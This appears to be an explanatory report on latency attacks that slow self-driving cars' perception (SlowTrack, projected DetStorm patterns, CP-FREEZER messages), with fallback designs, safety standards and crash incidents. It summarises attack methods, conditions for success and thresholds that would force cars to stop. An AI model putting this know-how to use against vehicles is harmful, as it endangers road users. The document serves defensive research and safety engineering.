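SlowTrack, an attack by Ma and colleagues, causes a lasting slowdown by filling the tracker's list with false objects. A single bad frame does less harm, because the common type of tracker keeps a new object only if the detector reports it in enough consecutive frames. SlowTrack alters a whole sequence of frames so that false objects enter the list and stay on it.

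Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on two sets of recorded video and three desktop GPUs. The attack increased perception time by an average of 28.4 times its normal value, ranging from 9.5 to 51.3 depending on the combination, the video and the GPU. All of this evidence comes from digital attacks, in which the attacker changes the image data directly and knows the detector's structure and parameters.

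The crash rates come from a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. Ma and colleagues added delays to the car's perception, based on their GPU measurements, rather than feeding it the altered images. They used two scenes, one where another car changes lanes and one at an intersection with stop signs. The table compares SlowTrack with two earlier attacks on NMS. It gives the perception time under attack on an RTX 2080 Ti and the crash rate over 20 simulated runs.

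| Tracking system | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 199 ms, 15% | 411 ms, 35% | 1,082 ms, 95% |
| FairMOT | 359 ms, 20% | 914 ms, 40% | 1,731 ms, 100% |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms, 0% | 427 ms, 40% | 621 ms, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms, 45% | 3,195 ms, 50% | 4,101 ms, 100% |

The car never crashed without added delay. SlowTrack's crash rates average 95%, although the paper's introduction gives 70%. Ma and colleagues' figure of around 30% for earlier attacks averages 20% for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload.

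Longer delays do not always lead to more crashes in this table. Overload slowed BoT-SORT to 3.2 seconds per frame and led to crashes in half the runs, while SlowTrack slowed ByteTrack to 0.6 seconds and led to crashes in 85%. Ma and colleagues name only SORT's times as the basis for the delays they added, so it is unclear how they obtained separate crash rates for the other three systems. The simulation is reasonable evidence that delays of about a second can cause crashes, but it does not show how much delay is safe.

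Adding only delay also leaves out the false objects. A real planner might brake for them, which could prevent some crashes and cause others. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, SlowTrack lowered a standard tracking score from 57.19 to 1.08 on a Jetson AGX Orin. So although finishing the slow frames would give the planner newer results than dropping them, those results would be almost useless.

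Dropping slow inputs could even prolong the slowdown. Trackers remove expired objects after matching. If a deadline stops the tracker before that step, the false objects stay on the list, and the next frame may also overrun, even if it shows an ordinary street. A system that stops its tracker at a deadline therefore also needs a way to shorten the list.

Ma and colleagues also tried altering only a patch of the image, which slowed perception even more. This preliminary test was digital, and they say it is still unclear whether SlowTrack would work well in the physical world.

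### Patterns projected onto the surroundings

Two research teams have slowed perception by projecting light that a real camera records. Earlier attempts with printed patches had failed. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports that one such patch left perception time at 30 ms, the same as without an attack. With projected patterns, the delay averaged 2.5 seconds across several perception systems, scenes and computers. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists a 97% collision rate for this attack in a simulator.

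*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests DetStorm, which projects patterns onto surfaces such as walls, signs and other vehicles. The researchers ran 34 attacks outdoors, 15 of them in daytime, on a test car controlled by a human operator. The car's camera recorded the patterns while the car drove, turned and parked. The researchers measured the delay later by replaying the recordings while the car was stationary. The tests therefore used real projected light and real camera images, but the delayed results never controlled the car.

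| Processor | Ordinary frame | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 130 ms | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 110 ms | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti, as in the test car | 62 ms | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 35 ms | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 13 ms | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The 8.1 seconds reported for DetStorm is the longest delay on the slowest board, the Jetson Nano. The average delay on that board was close to the maximum, so most attacked frames were probably slow. On the RTX 3080, the average delay was about a fortieth as long, and the longest delay was more than three times the average, so the attacked frames may have been a mixture of slow and nearly ordinary ones.

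How long this kind of slowdown lasts depends on how long the pattern stays in the camera's view. The outdoor tests involved distances of up to 8 metres, though this is not a proven limit. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 8 metres in 0.8 seconds, less time than the test car's GPU needed for an average attacked frame. The car might therefore process one very slow frame and then an ordinary one, and a cutoff works well in that case. A car parking at 1.5 m/s would have the pattern in view for more than five seconds. Muller and colleagues also consider a projector on a vehicle that follows the target, which could prolong the attack at higher speeds.

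The pattern also has to cover much of the scene. The number of false objects reached only a fifth of its peak when the attacker could use 82% of the image, and half its peak at 97%. An attacker can't project onto the sky, so a car facing a garage wall is a far easier target than one on an open road.

The dangerous outcomes occurred in a separate simulation using Autoware, in which a stalled car blocked an intersection. When the delay was 0.27 seconds or more, the camera system failed to perceive the obstacle. In clear weather the laser scanner detected it at the last moment and the car braked at about 8 m/s², much harder than in normal driving. In rain the scanner missed it too, and the cars collided. The RTX 2080 Ti's average delay is well above 0.27 seconds, but the RTX 3080 would exceed that delay only on its slower frames. The threshold applies only to this scene and would change with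 the car's speed and distance.

### Messages from other cars

In cooperative perception, each car processes data sent by other cars, so an attacker can slow a car's perception without reaching its camera. In the CP-FREEZER attack, a malicious car alters the laser data it shares, which gives the receiving car's NMS many more boxes to compare. The attacker has to know the receiving car's perception software.

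Wang, Song and colleagues ran their test on the computer installed in their test vehicle, which had an RTX 2080 Super. They loaded an existing dataset into it and emulated the sensors and radio messages. No car drove during the test, although they describe the setup as a real vehicle testbed. They counted an attack as successful if a frame took more than 1.5 seconds.

| Program | Ordinary average | Average under attack | Standard deviation under attack | Frames over 1.5 s | Frames over 1.5 s on an RTX 4090 |
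|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 39 ms | 2.98 s | 8% of average | 99.6% | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 50 ms | 4.08 s | 4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 42 ms | 1.01 s | 49% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Where2comm | 51 ms | 2.25 s | 14% | 96.9% | 0.6% |

Only CoAlign matches the paper's headline result of more than 3 seconds per frame with 100% success. On the more powerful RTX 4090, almost every frame of the other three programs took less than 1.5 seconds. Their averages there still ranged from about 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, far too slow for a car that needs an update every 100 ms.

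The small standard deviations are the best evidence here that an attack can slow frame after frame. CoAlign's times under attack varied by only 4% around an average of 4.08 seconds, so nearly every frame took about four seconds. With a 100 ms cutoff, the car would get no cooperative results while the attack messages continued, whereas if it waited, it would get one about every four seconds.

A better response is to drop the sender's messages and keep processing frames from the car's own sensors. The car loses its wider view but can still perceive its surroundings. Wang, Song and colleagues expect cars to revert to single-car perception in the same way when someone jams the radio.

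Finding the malicious sender can itself take too long. ROBOSAC, an existing defence, finds the sender by repeatedly running the perception program on data that is already slow to process. It restored most of the detection accuracy lost to the attack, but it raised AttFusion's slowdown on the RTX 4090 from 81-fold to 778-fold, or about 14 seconds per frame. Retraining the programs on attacked data did not help either. Most of them stopped detecting anything, and the one that still worked remained almost 19 times slower under attack.

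### EVADE's case against NMS attacks

*Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, challenged the practical importance of NMS attacks and introduced EVADE, a framework for judging whether an attack would work outside the laboratory. Monteuuis has also helped to build such attacks, as a co-author of the DetStorm and CP-FREEZER papers.

According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the evaluation covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. Images made to slow one YOLO version or size did not slow another. Patterns meant to work on any image also failed when the images came from a different dataset, even when both datasets contained driving scenes.

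Other studies support this finding. Chen and colleagues found no transfer between YOLOv5 models when they tested Overload, and DetStorm slowed only the detector its designers had made the pattern for. An attacker can prepare one pattern against several detectors at once, but Muller and colleagues note that the effect does not extend to other detectors.

Attackers need to know the exact detector, which is a serious obstacle. It may be less serious for cars, because many cars of the same model probably run identical software, and one leaked copy would expose them all. Converting a detector to another file format did not stop the attacks in the EVADE tests. A pattern can also do harm when used on a detector it was not designed for. In 63% of such cases, DetStorm's patterns suppressed real objects instead of adding false ones.

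EVADE's conclusion that attacks cannot push NMS past 100 to 500 ms on a GPU is less well supported. Gu and colleagues reply that Monteuuis and colleagues calculated this limit from microbenchmarks, which are short timing tests of one operation, and did not time each attack on each platform.

The DetStorm measurements are hard to reconcile with that calculation. NMS ran on the GPU in those tests and accounted for an average of 41% of the delay across all the experiments. At that share, NMS alone would have taken about 0.7 of the 1.79 seconds on the test car's GPU. The NMS software or settings may have differed between the two studies. EVADE left DetStorm out for lack of public code, although the DetStorm paper links to a code repository. EVADE also argued that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but Gu and colleagues point out that it inferred this rather than measured it.

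A per-frame time budget is also a poor test of a sustained attack. A frame that takes 200 ms meets a 500 ms budget, but if every frame takes 200 ms and the system processes one at a time, the planner gets only five results per second.

The cap of 10 detections per image was the most striking defence in the evaluation, bringing the output under attack close to the 5 boxes that ordinary images produced. Gu and colleagues reply that the cap limits only how many boxes are output, so a shorter output does not show that NMS did less computation. On a street with 20 real objects, the cap would also discard at least half of them.

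There is better evidence for limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS. DetStorm's delays fell rapidly on all five processors once the limit was lowered to about 3,000. The right limit depends on the software, though. CP-FREEZER caused its delays of several seconds with a limit of 1,000, probably because overlaps take longer to compute for rotated 3D boxes than for upright rectangles. Lower limits helped, but perception was still up to 20 times slower than normal.

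EVADE's results apply to NMS in one family of detectors, not to the tracker, where SlowTrack does most of its damage. In *TrackFlood*, the slowdown moves to the tracker even when the detector has no NMS. Gu and colleagues add that the original NMS studies often left out the most important settings, including the image size and the limit on boxes entering NMS.

### Measurements from real roads

The survey by Gu and colleagues compares 13 attacks on perception. Researchers built all 13 and tested none of them in a full on-road deployment. Companies that operate self-driving cars could supply much of the missing evidence from their own logs.

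For each frame, such a log would need to record the time of capture, the start and finish of every step, the number of boxes entering NMS, the number reaching the tracker, and the length of the tracker's list. It should also record the processor's clock speed and what else was running, so that developers can tell whether a slowdown came from a crowded scene, shared hardware or heat. The log also needs to include frames that the system skipped or abandoned, because otherwise the worst slowdowns would be missing.

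Developers could use these records to count how often late frames come in runs of one, two, four or twenty, and under what conditions. Long runs may be rare, so the count has to cover many hours of driving. If 1,000 hours contained no run of four or more, developers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 330 hours. A fleet of 500 cars driving eight hours a day would record 4,000 hours in a day.

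The same logs could reveal attacks. Warning signs would include a sudden large increase in boxes with no match in the laser scanner's data, slowdowns in many cars at the same place, and slowdowns that begin when a particular car starts sending messages. Finding none of these signs would show that attacks had been rare so far, but future attacks could still succeed.

Finding out how many frames in a row an attack can delay, and whether the car still brakes in time, requires a test track. The car would drive repeatedly towards a soft dummy obstacle, at different speeds, while a projected pattern or live radio messages slow its computer.

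## What the car should do when perception misses its deadline

A car will sometimes have no recent perception result to drive by, however it handles slow inputs. Shumailov and colleagues suggested that slowing to a stop in the lane while alerting the driver might be an appropriate response to an attack. This fallback came from draft safety standards of the time, which called for it when a self-driving car became confused.

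A developer who adopts it still has to decide how the car detects that perception has failed, how long the car may keep driving and where it may stop. There may also be nobody to alert. Under the SAE definitions reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023), a Level 4 system has to carry out the fallback itself, even if no human responds to a request to take over.

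### Detecting that no result has arrived

A stalled perception program cannot report its own failure, so engineers use a watchdog timer that counts down separately from the program it monitors. The program resets the timer each time it delivers a result. If the timer reaches zero, it starts the fallback.

Suppose perception results normally arrive every 100 ms, each based on a camera frame captured 60 ms earlier, and the watchdog allows 300 ms between results. If the program stalls just after delivering a result, the watchdog reacts when that result's frame is 360 ms old. At 20 m/s, the car has travelled 7.2 metres since the camera captured it.

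A watchdog that checks only for activity can miss a serious delay. In the earlier example of a first-come queue, the system delivered a result every 250 ms during a run of slow frames, although the results were up to 3.2 seconds out of date. Each result would have reset a 300 ms watchdog timer. The reset should therefore depend on when the camera captured the frame, not on when the program finished processing it. The watchdog also needs its own clock and preferably its own processor, because an overloaded processor could delay the timer too.

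A short time limit causes false alarms. Suppose cars stopped after any run of four or more slow frames. At the rates in the earlier example, a fleet of 500 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would make one or two of these stops a day if slow frames were independent, and about 100,000 if they clustered. A car should therefore respond to a few late frames with something milder than a stop.

### Why a missing result must not look like an empty road

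If the software returns an empty list of objects when it abandons a frame, the planner may treat the road as clear and accelerate. Each result should therefore include the areas that perception examined, the capture time, and whether the computation finished. The planner then needs three labels for the space around the car: free, occupied and unknown.

Space that the last perception result showed as free becomes unknown as that result ages. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s from a kerb one metre from the car's path can reach the path in about 0.7 seconds. After that, an image of an empty kerb no longer shows that the path is clear.

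The "unknown" label affects how the car drives only if the planner has a rule for it, such as limiting speed so that the car can stop within the space confirmed to be free.

### Four stages from coasting to stopping

As the newest result ages, the car can respond in stages:

- coast on predictions for a limited time;
- slow down, so that it can tolerate a longer delay;
- hand over to a simpler, independent system;
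- stop.

While coasting, the car follows its last planned path, which a handler like D3's can shift to the car's current position. The car can coast for at most the tolerable delay from the stopping formula. This limit has to be shorter near a busy pavement, because people could step out.

Slowing down helps when results still arrive but arrive late. If the car knows that a distance *s* ahead is free, has a total delay *t* and can brake at *a*, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

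√(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*) − *at*

The table applies this to a car with 40 metres of free road and braking at 6 m/s².

| Total delay before braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 333 ms | 20.0 m/s |
| 1 second | 16.7 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 13.0 m/s |
| 4 seconds | 8.5 m/s |

A car can thus make up for a tripled delay by driving about a sixth slower. But if perception results stop altogether, every metre the car travels uses up road that the last result showed to be free. Slowing gently from 20 to 15 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes 2.5 seconds and 44 metres, so a car without new results has to start braking to a stop well before that slowdown would finish.

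In the third stage, another system takes over. *Safely scheduling offloading of computing tasks for an autonomous vehicle* (Al Faruque, Sakr and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that sends its sensor data to a remote computer to save energy. If the car estimates that the answer would take at least as long as the maximum acceptable wait, it uses an onboard neural network instead. Because the car relies on an estimate, it can switch before the deadline passes.

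Under a latency attack, the substitute must also avoid the step that the attacker slowed, so it can't be a second camera network with the same NMS and tracker. A radar with a simple braking rule on its own processor would keep working, but it detects much less, so the car would have to drive slowly or only keep its lane and brake.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its last perception result showed 80 metres of free road. It coasts until that result is 300 ms old, then brakes at 2 m/s². At 600 ms, with no working backup, it brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops. It stops about 59 metres from where the camera captured the last processed frame, with 21 metres to spare. These thresholds are illustrative, and a car with only 50 metres of free road would have to react sooner or brake harder.

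Under the same thresholds, dropping slow frames instead of finishing them can change the fallback. In the earlier example with 250 ms frames, dropping a single slow frame left the newest result at most 260 ms old, so the car would only coast. During a run of 20 slow frames, finishing them kept the age to 550 ms, which would cause gentle braking, while dropping them let it reach 2,160 ms, which would cause a stop.

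The car should also wait until several results have arrived on time before it speeds up again. Otherwise, slow frames mixed with ordinary ones could make it brake and accelerate repeatedly.

### Patents on reacting to latency

*Latency Violation Prevention for Autonomous Vehicle Control Systems*, a US patent application published in July 2023, describes control software that runs ten times per second. Each 100 ms cycle has six slots of about 16.6 ms, one each for perception, positioning, prediction, planning, control and communication. If a stage does not finish in its slot, the system records a latency violation, along with the amount of unfinished work, the algorithm in use and conditions such as rain.

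A separate monitor can also compare running times with a threshold. The threshold may be statistical, such as the 99.9th percentile of earlier times, or based on safety, such as a 500 ms limit on the age of perception results. After enough violations within a set period, the system can lower the precision of its computations or change how the car drives, for instance by slowing down or keeping farther from other objects. It then checks for further violations and adjusts these settings gradually.

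The system also records where its software ran slowly. A fleet can combine these records into a map and route cars around streets that are likely to overload the software, such as those in a crowded shopping area in heavy rain. This prevents some slow frames, whereas a fallback only limits their consequences.

The example design's first-in, first-out buffer could make delays worse. The camera adds 30 images per second, so about three arrive per cycle, and a 16.6 ms slot leaves roughly 5.5 ms for each. If perception falls behind, it processes old images before new ones, which is the slowest of the policies compared earlier. Lowering the detector's precision would also do little against an attack that fills the tracker's list. The application presents no test results and does not show that any car on the road uses the design.

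King, Flanagan and colleagues, in *Safe system operation using latency determinations*, treat an unusual delay as a sign that something else has gone wrong in the system. In *Latency accommodation in trajectory generation*, the car calculates its safety distance from the average of recent delays, but an average responds weakly to a sudden overrun. If nine results took 100 ms and the tenth took a second, the average would be only 190 ms.

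### What standards and UN rules require

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, provides a way to calculate how fast a fallback must be. Its 2018 edition defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and react within that interval:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

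The standard gives no universal figure, so the manufacturer has to derive one for each hazard. At 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 metres away, the car has 1.33 seconds before it must start braking. A watchdog that needs 360 ms and brakes that need 150 ms together fit easily within that time. With the obstacle 35 metres away, the car has only 83 ms, so the same watchdog is too slow.

The main safety standards each cover part of the problem of slow inputs. ISO 26262 is an awkward fit because it addresses malfunctions, and an input can be slow even when nothing in the car is broken.

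| Standard | Subject | Where a slow input fits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Software that blocks or runs too long because of a fault |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from the limits of a function that works as designed | A crowded street that takes too long to process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | A slow network as a weakness of an AI component |
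| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | The safety case for vehicles that drive themselves | A risk that the developer must address with argument and evidence |

None of them sets a maximum reaction time for perception. ISO 21448 explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats, so an image designed to slow the car's perception falls mainly under other documents, such as the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155. These require manufacturers to analyse threats, but they do not limit how long such an image may delay the car's reaction. At a manufacturer, the team that handles slow software and the team that handles attackers could therefore each leave the problem to the other.

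The newest rules are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of two texts under separate international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

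These rules state duties in general terms. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the technical regulation required the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and to reduce the severity of collisions it could not avoid. The draft did not set "objective and quantitative performance requirements". A car that reacts too late would breach these duties whatever caused the delay, but inspectors would have no specific time limit to check against.

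The rules on fallback are more specific. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that rely on a person to resume control from those that do not. With the first kind, if the person is absent or does not respond, the vehicle must move by itself to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* records a December 2025 proposal by Germany and the UK to let an automated system fall back to assisted driving, which would still require an attentive driver.

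The drafters left some questions about fallback open. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the text did not require manufacturers to report a fallback that ended in an unsafe place or caused conflicts with other traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of that note (2026), the regulation also did not define an unsafe stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, in the same month, experts recommended removing an explanation of how the two kinds of system should handle fallback because they had not fully explored the differences.

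The final version of Regulation No. 185 included late changes to the fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so some of these gaps may have narrowed. The drafters planned to submit an interpretation guide to both texts in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) still governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, in a version consolidated in March 2026.

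### Late braking in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows how a car can react too late even when its sensors detect someone early, although it was not a latency attack. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path, according to the crash investigators' findings listed in METRO Magazine. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's way only 1.2 seconds before impact.

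Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the software treated an object of unknown type as stationary and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. A watchdog would probably not have reacted, because the system kept tracking Herzberg and producing results, even though those results treated an unknown object as harmless.

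Uber's engineers had also added a deliberate delay called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the system held back the brakes for one second. The delay was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The system alerted the human operator during that second, but she braked only after the impact.

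The stopping formula shows how much a one-second delay in braking can matter. Uber limited its tests in the area to 45 miles per hour, or about 20 m/s. At that speed, a car 1.2 seconds from impact is 24 metres away. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 8 m/s, but waiting a second first would leave it at 18.5 m/s. This example is not a reconstruction of the crash, and it ignores the time the brakes need to respond. Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* reported that the car's designers had not programmed it to brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash.

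Volvo had fitted the car with simpler driver-assistance functions that might have served as a backup, including some designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. But these switched off during tests of Uber's system, which left the human operator as the fallback. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but police had determined that she was watching a television programme. An alert is a poor fallback if the person has only a second to understand the scene and brake.

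### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

Tempe is an argument for reacting early and stopping when in doubt. Robotaxis that follow that rule have caused problems of a different kind.

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to much of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were supposed to stop at dead signals and take turns with other traffic, but many stayed where they were. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a review of city records by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes that day; together, they add up to more than 50 hours.

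Waymo's remote staff could normally help a stuck car, but the number of requests overwhelmed them. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters heading to the substation lost several minutes moving another. The cars had stopped because of an unfamiliar situation, not a slow computer. But a latency attack on many cars at once, or a software update that slowed perception, could cause the same shortage of remote staff.

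Other cases raise the question of where a car stops. A system malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road in Wuhan, China, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. In San Diego, a Waymo car stopped on light-rail tracks as the barriers came down around it. Two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through a barrier, as Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reported. Nobody was hurt, and the transit operator began investigating why the car had stopped there.

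Sudden stops can injure people inside the car too. In workplace-safety data obtained by TechCrunch and cited by Engadget, abrupt braking was the most common cause of injury to people testing self-driving cars, often because the software reacted to debris that was not there. Contractors for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said its software sometimes shut down and caused a dangerous stop.

Hard braking can also endanger the driver behind. Suppose a robotaxi and a car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the other car stops about 17 metres behind it, but if the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s², the other car hits it. A late fallback tends to need hard braking, so coasting too long shifts some danger to the traffic behind.

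These incidents show that a stationary car can still create danger, but not that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Engadget also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety report that Waymo's cars were in roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers. A better fallback would steer for a shoulder or parking space and avoid stopping at junctions, rail crossings and fire station exits. The planner could choose such a place each time it receives a good perception result, so that it already has one when perception fails. Reaching that place still requires a backup that can detect obstacles, so a car without one may have to stop in its lane.

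### Attacks that trigger the fallback

The main objection to any automatic stop is that an attacker who can delay perception enough to trigger it can halt cars at will, without having to cause a crash.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studied a related attack that makes a car's planning software too cautious. The attacker may force the car to make an emergency stop, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change it needs to reach its destination. The researchers chose this goal because they expected commercial driving software to be as conservative as possible. They warned that such stops can themselves be dangerous, for example on a motorway exit ramp, or when a blocked lane forces other drivers into oncoming traffic.

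On a quiet street, stopping usually does less harm than continuing without perception, because a stopped car there mostly causes delay. The case for stopping is weaker on a motorway or a railway crossing, or when the car would block an ambulance behind it.

Another reply is that people can already stop a cautious car by standing in front of it. According to AutoGuide's *General Motors Wants To Stop People Being Mean To Autonomous Vehicles*, General Motors has applied for a patent on a system that uses sensors and machine learning to recognise pedestrians who deliberately obstruct a car. The comparison with pedestrians answers the objection only for attacks on single cars, because a pedestrian can block only a few cars, while an attack through shared data could reach many at once. A projected pattern or a false radio message is also harder to trace than a person standing in the road.

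The graded response is better because it makes a stop harder to cause. With the thresholds in the earlier example, an attack that added 26 ms per frame, as Groundswell did on a desktop GPU, would not slow the car. DetStorm's average delay of 0.17 seconds on an RTX 3080 would cause gentle braking at most, and only its slowest frames might lead to a stop. On the test car's older processor, where the delay averaged 1.79 seconds, the car would stop unless an independent system took over. Faster hardware and caps on boxes and tracked objects therefore protect the fallback as well as the perception system.

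An independent backup reduces what the attacker gains, because the car can continue slowly or pull over. To disable the backup too, the attacker would need a second method that works on a different sensor.

The remaining risk is that many cars stop at once. A company can prepare for this by limiting how many cars operate in one area, keeping enough staff to recover them and giving emergency services a direct way to reach it. During the San Francisco blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that resolving one robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes on average. If an attack stranded 60 cars, five recovery crews working at that rate would need four hours to clear them.
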